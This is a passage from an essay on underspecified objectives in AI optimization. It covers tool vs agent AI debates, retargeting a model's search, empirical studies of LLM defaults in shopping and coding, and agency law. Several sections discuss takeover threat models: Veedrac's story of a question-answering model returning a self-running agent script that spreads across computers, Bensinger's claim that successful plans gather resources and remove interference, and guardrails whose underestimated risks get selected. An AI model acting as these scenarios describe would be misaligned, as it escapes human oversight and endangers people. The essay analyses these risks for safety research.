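The driver makes the same request to plain A* and to the faster version. Plain A* explores the ring road first and finds that it takes 11 minutes. The bridge might take only 10, so the program checks it and returns the bridge route. The faster version also starts with the ring road, but it stops when it finds the 11-minute route because the bridge's inflated total is 16.

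A defender of the capability view can say that the second program is simply worse by a minute. But for hard problems no program finds the best answer. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube, but that doesn't tell them how to find the shortest one. Yudkowsky concluded that a powerful AI's answer to a hard question would be a "cross-product" of the objective and everything that makes some answers easier for the AI to invent than others. That second factor is inductive bias, which he thought matters more as the goal gets harder.

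### A route and a plan compared

Suppose a driver asks for the quickest route to a clinic, and a health minister asks for a plan to end malaria in her country within five years. At most a few routes would satisfy the driver, all made of turns onto existing roads. The minister's request might be met by draining wetlands, releasing mosquitoes engineered to die out, moving villages away from rivers, or paying every household to use bed nets. Each of these plans would end malaria if it worked, but their other effects on the country would differ greatly. Her request rules out nearly every plan anyone could write, but it leaves open most of the choices voters would blame her for.

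The driver can also read the whole route and knows what a left turn involves. Yudkowsky pointed out that the full explanation for why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. A medical planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, and nobody could confirm that it would work by reading the sequence. Programmers could require that people understand the plan, but the system would then select its output partly for its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

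In the comments, Karnofsky proposed a procedure to deal with this. The program would compute a plan, print it in a fixed format and answer questions about its effects. People would keep adjusting the program until the plan looked safe, then carry out the plan by other means. Yudkowsky replied with an example of two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. The printout may not mention the music, because a full list of consequences would never end and something has to select which ones to report. The summary therefore depends on choices that nobody specified, and so does the minister's decision.

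Karnofsky answered that ordinary software overcomes this difficulty all the time. A dump of Google Maps' calculations would mean nothing to him, but the map shows him what he needs. This works because people already agree on what matters about a drive, whereas they don't agree on what matters about a five-year campaign against malaria. The two men also disagreed about whether anyone could explain the recommendations of the program that won a million-dollar prize from Netflix, a blend of 107 algorithms, though Karnofsky called his own view an intuition.

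The third difference is how far the side effects reach. A single driver adds one car to the road, but a navigation app directs thousands. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, describes drivers as becoming "appendages" of the app, and notes that routing each of them separately can slow everyone down through what mathematicians call Braess's paradox. In the textbook example, 4,000 drivers cross a town by two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes T/100 minutes when T cars use it, and a wide road, which always takes 45. With the drivers split evenly, everyone needs

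2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes

Now suppose an app reveals a side street that takes almost no time and lets drivers use both narrow roads and neither wide one. For any one driver this is always quicker, so everyone does it, and the trip takes

4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes

No driver can save time by going back to a wide road, because that trip now takes 40 + 45 = 85. Every driver asked for the quickest route and got it, given what the others were doing. Any accurate app would have given the same advice. The capability view is right that each route is its driver's own, but no driver's objective included the jam.

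A route does this kind of damage only if many people follow it, but the minister's signature alone is enough to put her plan into effect, and engineered mosquitoes may then cross three borders.

Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't got far in explaining exactly what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion. The comparison gives part of an answer, because a driver who approves a route endorses more or less all of it, whereas the minister endorses only the parts of the plan she has read and understood and merely permits the rest.

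### Why tools turn into agents

Karnofsky expected tool AI to be the default because most software he knew worked as a tool. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky was noticing only the software that people interact with directly. A car's software changes the fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

Gwern makes two further arguments that tools will lose out to agents. The first is economic. People who ask for directions want to be at the destination, and would skip the driving if they could. Human involvement also limits how fast the whole system can work. If human review takes up half the time in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's pace.

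The second argument is about intelligence. An agent can do whatever a tool does by only giving answers, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It should often be better, because it can choose which data to collect or how long to work on each part of a problem, and so learn more from the same effort. For instance, a program that plays Go and examines the positions good play leads to will learn much more than a tool that studies random positions.

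These arguments are about performance and don't refute Karnofsky's claim about safety. But Gwern's forecast has proved more accurate, since developers now sell agents that write and run code without asking for approval at each step. Karnofsky had anticipated that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and thought security measures were the way to stop them. Competition also puts pressure on Drexler's arrangement, in which models draft alternative plans and people choose among them. The arrangement could work, but each choice takes time, and people who rarely overrule a system lose the skill to do so. Gwern's example is drivers who follow GPS directions without thinking. Their approval is still a step in the process, but it is no longer much evidence of what they wanted.

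### A search that can be given a new target

The strongest later version of the capability view looks inside the model. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) that people might take control of an AI's search directly. He makes two assumptions. One is that a capable model develops an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends. The other is that it also develops a general-purpose search process, which works on whatever target it receives. If both hold, researchers could do the following:

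1. Find the model's concept of the desired target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

He calls this "Just Retarget the Search". In Flint's terms, the system would be retargetable and would have a high degree of duality, with the part that sets the target cleanly separate from the part that searches. Samuel's claim that a machine's intentions all come from people would then have a physical basis, since someone could point to where people put the intention in.

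The best objection comes from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, in the comments on Wentworth's post. A model with enough computing power for 10¹⁵ operations can't examine 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, so most of the selection happens when it decides which plans to consider. If it compares a million, choosing the best one takes about 20 bits of selection, while narrowing 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities down to that million takes about 312, so retargeting the comparison would leave 94% of the selection unchanged.

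Wentworth replied that a search can generate its own shortcuts for a new target. Someone planning a path through a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to estimate the distance remaining. This works for any start and finish. If a model's shortcuts are all like this, the 312 bits follow the target too, and the capability view is right about nearly everything. If training has built the shortcuts around one goal, they belong to the search.

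Another commenter thought the second case more likely and offered the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Its shortcuts are designed for winning, so someone who wanted it to hold as many pawns as possible at some point in the game would have to discard its knowledge of which moves tend to win and its tables of solved endgames. Wentworth used people as a counterexample. He listed tasks that one colleague had taken on over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Somebody who can do all that has a search that accepts new targets. Wentworth conceded that most people run on habit most of the time, and that a person with a single hardwired target would be quite unlike a normal human.

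Nobody yet knows which picture fits large models. *Searching for Search*, a later post, says that "we don't even know what 'search' is" beyond textbook algorithms. Retargeting was still part of Wentworth's program in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). A commenter there doubted that the first assumption would hold for human values, because concepts such as love and humor may come naturally only to minds built like ours.

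Wentworth says that the method leaves open which target to choose, and that he wouldn't trust it with a superintelligence, where a nearly correct target could be disastrous. Retargeting would make the search follow the objective but wouldn't shrink the acceptable set. If the target were "no malaria", a search that followed it perfectly could still move the villages. "What the minister intends" would be a better target, since she presumably intends to leave people in their homes. But the search would then have to infer her intentions on many matters she has never considered, and she may have none on some of them.

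### Danger in the plans themselves

Karnofsky and Wentworth both try to keep the machine from adding an aim of its own. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, argues that this would not be enough. In its central story, a user has a language model with no wants, no memory between questions and only a few seconds' worth of connected thought. The user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model returns a short script that would prompt the model for ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run all of that code.

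A model that has become good at answering questions can find this script because it is a good answer, without having any goal of becoming an agent. If the user runs the script, it may crash or place a dozen unwanted orders. In Veedrac's worst case, the copies of the model improve the script until it coordinates itself across every computer it can reach, with fatal results.

Both substitutions partly favor the capability view. Another model of equal ability might well return a similar script, and a request for 5,000 paperclips from a local shop would not have produced it. The direction came from the words "a better way". But the user never had a self-running program in mind, and would endorse it only by reading it and deciding to go ahead.

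In the story, the user reads the script and doesn't run it. Veedrac accepts that this could count in favor of systems that only give answers, and responds with a second case, in which the user builds a paperclip factory using only the system's advice. The advice leads to self-replicating machines that are under the user's full control, but that a single string of data could turn into a weapon that kills everyone. The argument assumes that very effective methods for ordinary goals tend to be close to catastrophic ones, and that someone will eventually take the remaining step. The first assumption is plausible for a few technologies but much less so for bed nets. For a crude script to cause a global disaster, many separate steps would also have to succeed, as Veedrac's own list of likelier outcomes suggests. A commenter on the post complained that it starts from an intuition and treats agency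 and optimizing power as independent, which they clearly are not.

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the story. He thinks the basic danger of superintelligent AI is the power it gives people, whether or not they lose control of any system. On that view, the danger would remain even if the optimization were wholly the user's own.

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI argues that the danger lies in the plans that would achieve an ambitious goal, whoever asks for them and whatever produces them. He imagines picking a plan at random, with shorter plans more likely, from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal. He expects that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Hard goals require a lot of knowledge and capability, which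 can also do harm in other ways, and a plan is more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes anyone who might interfere.

If Bensinger is right about the set of successful plans, the minister could ask only for success and get a plan whose harmlessness her objective didn't select for. If only one successful plan in a thousand is harmless, choosing a harmless one takes about ten more bits of selection than her objective supplies, and those bits most likely come from the search's inductive bias. People usually raise the gap-filling view when a machine has done something its user dislikes, but here the choice the minister left open kept everyone alive.

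The argument's weak point is the random draw, because nobody picks plans that way. A model that has learned from human writing will tend to propose the sort of plan humans write, and most of those don't involve killing anyone. One commenter on Bensinger's post noted that training doesn't sample evenly either, even among networks that perform well, because it favors simple ones, but the commenter wasn't sure how much this mattered to the argument. The minister can also add conditions, each of which removes some of the dangerous plans. Bensinger's claim is most troubling for goals so ambitious that no familiar kind of plan would achieve them, because the search then has few human examples to imitate. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he describes the reasons people expect disaster as a probabilistic judgment from many lines of evidence, not as a proof.

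### Steering at every step

One response is to involve the person well before the final approval. In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus proposed that people should guide a language model's text as it is generated instead of delegating research to AI agents. A model trained only to predict text is inventive but tends to drift, so the person keeps the work directed at a long-term aim. Interfaces such as Loom display possible continuations of a text as a branching tree, and the person picks a branch, edits it and asks for more. Kees and janus wrote that the human remains "the only one steering".

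The person steers more than the minister does. Each choice among eight continuations supplies three bits, so a hundred choices add 300 bits to the original request. The claim that the person is "the only one" steering is harder to defend, because the model decides which eight branches appear. As Shah objected to Wentworth, the choice among candidates may matter less than whatever generated them. The person can type a ninth continuation, but has to think of it first. Gwern's economic argument also applies, since a rival who leaves an agent running overnight saves the time that a hundred choices take.

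Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) that an AI can do exactly what people intend and still reduce their power to direct events later, because it can change what they intend. They illustrate this with simulations in which simple learning systems recommend actions. A minister who has relied on the same planner for ten years may still control its plans, in the sense that they change whenever her wishes do, but that control means less if her wishes came from reading the planner's summaries.

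Teachers and newspapers also shape people's wishes, but few would say this means a minister's decisions aren't her own. Mitelut and his colleagues need a way to tell harmful influence from ordinary influence. They propose making the preservation of human agency an explicit objective. They argue that AI systems will increasingly have to judge whether an action preserves it, but that judgment would be one more decision the AI's search makes on people's behalf.

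### Scientist AI

In 2025, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues revived the non-agentic proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to pursue it. Their *Scientist AI* would have one part that builds theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts would account for uncertainty, so the system would assign probabilities to many possible theories instead of relying on one.

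Unlike Karnofsky's tool, which finds the highest-scoring action and describes it, a Scientist AI looks for explanations and estimates how likely statements are to be true, so in its basic form it recommends nothing. The minister could ask how likely a particular plan is to end malaria, or to flood a neighboring country, but she would have to supply the plan. Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was below a set limit.

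People still have to decide what the guardrail counts as harm and how much risk it accepts. If the limit is a 1% chance of harm per action, and an agent takes a thousand actions a day that each have a 0.9% chance, the guardrail will allow all of them and nine a day will cause harm on average.

When the Scientist AI is used as an adviser, the choice of plan stays with the minister only while she proposes the plans herself. An official could write a program that generates ten thousand plans, uses the Scientist AI to estimate each one's chances of success and of serious harm, and keeps the most promising. That program would do the same job as the first half of Karnofsky's tool, although none of its parts recommends a plan. It would also tend to pick plans whose dangers the Scientist AI had underestimated, just as AlphaEvolve found the networks that its evaluator scored wrongly.

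## Language models given incomplete instructions

A request to end malaria leaves open more choices than anyone could list, but smaller requests are easier to study. Researchers can ask several language models for a fitness watch, a web server or a metaphor without specifying what kind, repeat each request many times, and tally the responses. The idea behind these tests comes from earlier work on predictive models.

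### Equal scores, different behavior

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, wanted to explain why models that do well on a test often disappoint in use. Training picks one predictor *f*, such as a program that labels photos, from a large family F of possible ones. Developers judge it by its risk, which is its average error on examples like those it trained on:

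R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)]

X is an input, Y is the right answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues write F\* for the set of near-optimal predictors, which are those in F that training could return and that have about the same low risk. F\* is the acceptable set when the objective is a test score. Training is underspecified if F\* has many members, and this matters when they behave differently on new kinds of input.

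One of their examples is a forecast made early in an epidemic. The forecaster has to estimate β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days they stay infectious. At first, cases grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so the forecaster can estimate only that difference from the early data. A β of 0.3 with a D of 5 gives a growth rate of 0.1, and so does a β of 0.15 with a D of 20. Both pairs fit the early cases, but in the standard model the first pair gives a peak of about 6% of the population infected at once and the second about 30%. The program's forecast depended on the value of D at which it started its search.

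The same thing happens in large models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photos, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated photos, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photos was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. The team also trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease, and their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

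A random seed is close to pure noise, but other parts of a search have a consistent bias. Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021), in *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, built images that a network could classify using either a simple feature or a complex one. A basic network always used the simple feature. Two networks with architectures designed for images sometimes ignored it and used the complex one, depending on how the simple feature lined up with the network's architecture. The designers of those architectures therefore influenced which feature the networks used, probably without knowing it.

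In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) offer a way to detect such gaps. They train several models on the same data and penalize them for relying on the same clues. If all the models still score well, the data did not determine which clue to use.

### What prompts leave out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to written instructions. In its example, a developer tells a travel chatbot to be friendly, avoid handling bookings and clarify vague preferences. The developer doesn't mention visas, so the chatbot may or may not tell a customer who asks for a week in China that she needs one.

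The team wanted to measure how often models fill such gaps well, so they drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and describing products. Each prompt stated only ten of the requirements. The team then checked the output of three models against all 20.

Leaving a requirement out of the instructions lowered the rate at which the models met it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The models were best at guessing requirements about format, such as opening with a summary (70.7%), and worst at guessing those that apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather (22.9%).

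A correct guess gives the developer what she wanted, but it doesn't show that she controlled the result. The chatbot would probably have opened with a summary even if she hated summaries and had forgotten to say so. Model updates show how little control she has, because they replace the search while her prompt stays the same. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text.

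Stating everything would make the instructions complete, but it can also make a model less likely to meet each requirement. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for a smaller model, Llama 3.3. Yang and colleagues used a program to select which requirements to state, which improved average performance by 3.8% and cut prompt length by more than 40%. These models are now old, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists.

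### Default programming languages

When someone asks for a program without naming a language, the model has to pick one. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models hundreds of such tasks, and the models used Python for 90 to 97% of them. The team then chose five projects that call for faster languages, such as C++ or Rust, and asked each model 100 times to write the initial code. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 pairings of model and project, and no model ever used Rust.

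One project was a low-latency trading platform, and seven of the eight models mostly used Python for it. A defender of the capability view could fairly say that the request didn't leave the choice of language open, because "low-latency" already counts against Python, and that the models met the objective badly. The request for a web server is a clearer example of an unspecified choice, because two Python libraries, Flask and FastAPI, can both do the job. The models used Flask in 88% of their answers and FastAPI in 9%, although FastAPI was gaining popularity faster.

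The defaults also differ from the advice the same models give. When Twist and colleagues asked each model to rank languages for the five projects, its top recommendation matched the language it had used most in only 7 of 40 cases. So a user can't find out what a model will do by default just by asking it what would be best.

All eight models are several generations old. Twist and colleagues also mention early evidence that coding agents use a wider range of libraries when they work in existing projects.

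### What a shopping agent buys

When a shopper leaves a choice open, a shopping agent can choose a product and buy it before anyone reviews the choice. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four. They told each agent that the shopper had no particular requirements and instructed it to "use your best judgment about what would work well for a typical person".

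The choice of product depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 bought a particular Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it about 25% of the time. In some categories, certain brands never sold.

The researchers then randomly changed the positions, prices, ratings and labels of the products, 500 times for each of eight categories, and fitted a statistical model to the purchases. If all eight products were identical and position made no difference, each place would have a 12.5% chance. The fitted model gives these chances instead:

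| Agent | Top row, 1st place | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Whole bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 41% |

The shopper can include some of these choices in the objective. Telling the agent that she cared about price made it more sensitive to price, and the newest models in the study almost never ignored a stated budget, color or brand. But telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference to its position bias, which remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list.

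This weakens one of the capability view's replies, that a search can fill a gap without serving a rival aim. The sellers have a stake in the sale even though the agent doesn't. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description to appeal to the shopping agents, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Because the shopper hadn't specified what she wanted, the seller could influence the purchase.

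### Time is a river

The shopping agents behaved differently from one another, but models are more alike in open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They converted each answer to a list of numbers and scored how closely pairs of lists matched, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in the Qwen family gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about wealth and success.

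In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study on 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. Among 43 older models from the original study, the figure was 90.2%.

Schaeffer and colleagues nevertheless think the evidence for a "hivemind" is weak. Jiang and colleagues use the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the *same* request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically have a similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32% of them score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of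 the effect remains. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

Neither study compares the models with people, who have also long described time as a river. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to collect human answers, but suspected that language models wrote most of them.

As with the chicken in the parent's dinner plan, the similarity of the models' answers doesn't mean the request required a river. Some of the same 750 answers compare time to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier. The models give similar answers because they have similar biases, perhaps from overlapping training data, though Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open.

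Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request in five ways across the 12 topics, including one that told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea made up about 35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

### Searches that depend on what the model expects

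A model's habits can also affect the result when a person supplies an exact score. In the MIT thesis *Searching with Intuition*, Kaashoek (2025) had language models rewrite text to maximize various scores, some more intuitive than others. How well the models did depended partly on how closely the score matched their priors, the expectations they had formed in training. They could also improve a text without being told what the score rewarded. Kaashoek attributes their failures to an inability to find changes that raise the score, rather than to the greedy strategy of always taking the best next step.

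*Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026) describes agents that adjusted the settings of XGBoost, a program that makes predictions by combining many decision trees. Every version of the agent settled on trees five to seven levels deep and moderate values for the other settings. A standard optimizer, which does not draw on what people usually choose, found an unconventional combination with trees eight levels deep that all the agents missed. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), a language model also explored less of the space of possible solutions than the standard methods did. This worked well when good solutions were plentiful, but badly on physical tasks where the best solution was isolated.

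These results bear on Wentworth's hope that people could give a model's search any target they like. A model's shortcuts seem to work best for targets that resemble what people have wanted before. Someone with an unusual objective may get a conventional answer that serves it less well and, with no other search for comparison, may conclude that nothing better exists.

### Whether models ask first

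A model that notices a gap in its instructions can ask about it, and the answer then becomes part of the objective. But Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which language models often failed to detect that a request was ambiguous. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites work that found models respond to gaps by hedging or refusing as well as by asking. It also mentions a system that rewrites the user's instructions to allow for missing details. This improves the responses, but the details still don't come from the user.

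Developers can also discourage questions. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes an experiment in which a shopping agent is told that the user wants the purchase completed without interruptions. The agent may ask for clarification "only if unavoidable", and stopping at a recommendation counts as failing to complete the task. An agent that guesses under these instructions is doing what its developer asked, so a low rate of questions wouldn't show that the model itself prefers to guess.

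As a safeguard in the same experiment, a second, cheaper model judges whether the shopper's stated concern and the product information justify the purchase. If they don't, the agent can only ask the shopper to confirm, so she sees the choice before paying, as she would with Karnofsky's tool.

Asking about everything would defeat the purpose of having an assistant. A question is worth asking when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the annoyance of being interrupted. If there is a 20% chance that the model will buy shoes the shopper has to return, and a return costs her $30 in postage and trouble, the expected loss is $6, so she should be willing to answer a question that bothers her less than losing $6 would. But the model usually has to estimate all three numbers, so the shopper's instructions often leave it to decide which choices to hand back to her.

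### Measuring the prompt's share

Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a way to calculate how much of an output comes from the user. They divide the information that the user's input shares with the output by the total information in the output. For an input *x* and an output *y*, this is

share = [log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y*)] / [−log *p*(*y*)]

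where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the model would write *y* without the input, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it would do so with the input. Suppose a paragraph has a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰ without the prompt and 2⁻⁶⁰ with it. The paragraph contains 300 bits of information, of which the prompt accounts for 240, so the user's share is 80%.

This improves on a simple count of bits because it doesn't treat every possible text as equally likely. It makes sense for a user who pastes in her own essay and asks for corrections, since the essay makes the corrected version far more probable. (It would give her the same share if a friend had written the essay.)

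The formula wrongly counts the model's inductive bias as the user's contribution whenever the bias makes the output predictable. For example, a model might answer every request for a metaphor about time with the same sentence about a river. That sentence then has a probability of 1 given the request, so the formula gives the user a share of 100%, although she never mentioned a river. If the model's answers were more varied, her share for the same request would be lower.

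It can also give too little weight to a real decision. If a model uses Python 97% of the time, adding "in Python" to a request contributes only about 0.04 bits. If it uses Rust once in a thousand times, adding "in Rust" contributes about ten. Two programmers who thought equally hard about the language would get very different amounts of credit, because one of them happened to agree with the default. The formula measures how much the prompt changed the model's predictions, which isn't the same as how much of the result the user controlled or would endorse. (Whether a prompt makes someone an author is a further question, for copyright law.)

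### Disclosing, overriding and welcoming defaults

A defender of the capability view can accept all these measurements and reply that a default is only a starting point, since a programmer who wants Rust can ask for it. On this view, a choice the user could have changed with one word is hers if she doesn't change it.

That works when she knows the choice exists and the model follows her instruction, as with the programming language or a watch's brand or color. It doesn't work for a product's position on the page. Most shoppers would never think to mention position, and the agents didn't ignore it when told to. The company that runs the agent could remove the pattern by shuffling the products before each purchase, much as a kidney exchange can shuffle its solver's list, but the shopper usually can't do this herself.

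Disclosure would help with choices that users don't know about. Asking the agent to explain itself is probably not enough. Allouah and colleagues told the agents in their standard prompt to give their reasons and state their assumptions, and the position effects still appeared. A company could publish measurements of each model's choices over many purchases, which would show effects that an agent is unlikely to mention when it explains a single purchase.

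People may also welcome a default. Someone who asks for a decent toothpaste often doesn't want to think about toothpaste. Twist and colleagues point out that Python is easy to read and that code using well-known libraries tends to run. This helps a beginner who couldn't have chosen between languages. If she knows roughly what the model tends to do and is glad it does, she endorses the default, just as a kidney exchange committee can endorse its solver's rule.

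However, her endorsement covers only the model she knew. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the shopping agent switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, and sales shifted substantially between products, even though the shoppers' requests had not changed. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers list the requirements they care about, including those they leave out of the prompt, and test all of them whenever the model changes.

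## Employees and contractors

A manager who replaces one assistant with another can repeat her instructions word for word and get different results, because the new assistant makes different choices about what the instructions leave open. Developers face the same problem when a model changes. Employers have long faced it, and the law has detailed rules about which of an assistant's choices bind the manager.

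The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the main American summary of the rules. It isn't itself law, but courts often follow it. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (American Law Institute, 2006) defines *agency* as the relationship that arises when a principal asks an agent to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees. An agent in this sense is a person with legal duties. *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2011) gives bank tellers as an example. A cash machine does some of a teller's work but isn't an agent.

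### Booking the cheapest venue

Suppose Helen runs a small charity for people recovering from gambling addiction. She tells her assistant, Omar, to "book the cheapest venue" for a meeting of 80 people in May.

Omar has *actual authority* to do something if he reasonably believes, from what Helen has conveyed to him, that she wants him to do it. His authority includes acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", according to the section of the Restatement reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025). Helen didn't mention signing a hire agreement or paying a deposit, but Omar may do both because a booking normally requires them. If two suitable halls tie at $900, he may pick either, and the charity owes the money to the one he picks.

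Omar's authority can also be narrower than Helen's words. Suppose the cheapest room in town costs $700 and is above a casino. The Restatement requires him to read her instruction as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context and anything he knows about what she means. He knows what the charity does, so he has no actual authority to book the room, although a constraint solver given the same request would return it.

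In an Open Casebook example, a collector's agent goes to buy some gaming books from a seller who turns out to have bullied the collector at school. The seller adds a clause that would send any claim about the bullying to private arbitration. The agent had authority to buy the books but not to give up an unrelated right to a trial, so the collector can refuse to honor the agreement.

*Apparent authority* can bind Helen to a choice she has forbidden. Suppose she privately tells Omar to spend no more than $1,000, and he signs a $3,000 agreement with a hotel. If Helen once told the hotel that Omar handles the charity's bookings, the hotel can reasonably believe that he may sign, and the charity owes $3,000. If the hotel had heard this only from Omar, the charity would owe nothing, because the belief must be traceable to something the principal said or did.

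Omar has broken his duty to stay within his actual authority, so the charity may be able to recover its loss from him. The rule protects the hotel, which couldn't have known about Helen's limit, and doesn't imply that she wanted the hotel.

### Approving a booking afterwards

Even if Helen has never dealt with the hotel, she can choose to accept the booking. This is called *ratification*, which the Restatement, as quoted by the American Law Institute, defines as the "affirmance of a prior act done by another". Ratification gives the act the same effect as if the agent had actual authority from the start.

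To ratify an act, a principal must make "a conscious and affirmative decision" with full knowledge of all relevant events, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification*. Suppose the hotel charges $2,000 for cancellations and Omar forgot to say so. If Helen approves the booking believing she can cancel for free, her approval doesn't bind the charity.

Ratification is close to endorsement as defined earlier, but differs in two ways. First, a person can endorse one choice and regret another, whereas the Restatement requires Helen to accept or refuse the whole transaction, so she can't ratify the ballroom and reject the cancellation fee. Second, if Helen approves the agreement knowing she hasn't read it, a court may decide that she took the risk of whatever it contained. The parent who ordered groceries without reading the dinner plan would similarly be bound by a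 plan she had hardly endorsed.

Liking the result of another person's act isn't enough to ratify the act, or adopt it as one's own. The other person must also have done it, or claimed to do it, on one's behalf. In a case that the American Law Institute describes, a company sent an unlawful text-message advertisement, and the plaintiff claimed that five other businesses had ratified it. The Ninth Circuit held that they could not have, because the sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be.

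### Accidents on the way to the hall

Suppose Omar drives to inspect a hall and carelessly hits a cyclist. Under the Restatement, an employer is liable for the wrongs of employees acting within the *scope of their employment*, which covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control. The charity therefore owes the cyclist compensation even if Helen told Omar to drive carefully. If he had gone 30 miles out of his way to buy himself a guitar, the charity would probably owe nothing, because he would have been on "an independent course of conduct" that served none of its purposes. Omar is liable in both cases.

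If Helen hires a freelance event planner instead, the charity usually isn't liable for the crash, though there are exceptions, such as when Helen was careless in choosing the planner. For this rule, a worker is an employee if the person in charge directs, or has the right to direct, "the manner and means" of the job. Helen can tell the planner what she wants but not how to spend the day, so the planner is an *independent contractor*. But if she authorized the planner to sign for a hall, the booking binds the charity just as Omar's would have. Copyright law makes a related distinction between employees' work and commissioned work.

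So a booking binds Helen because of what she authorized, which roughly corresponds to the objective. Her liability for accidents depends instead on whether she had the right to control how the work was done, which roughly corresponds to the search. A person who uses a commercial AI agent resembles the planner's client in setting the goal but having no say in how the company trained the agent. However, the user can often watch each step and stop the agent, which few clients could do with a planner.

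### How people fill gaps in contracts

A complete contract would state what each side must do in every possible situation. Real contracts are incomplete because people can't foresee everything, extra clauses take time to negotiate, and courts can't check some things the parties care about.

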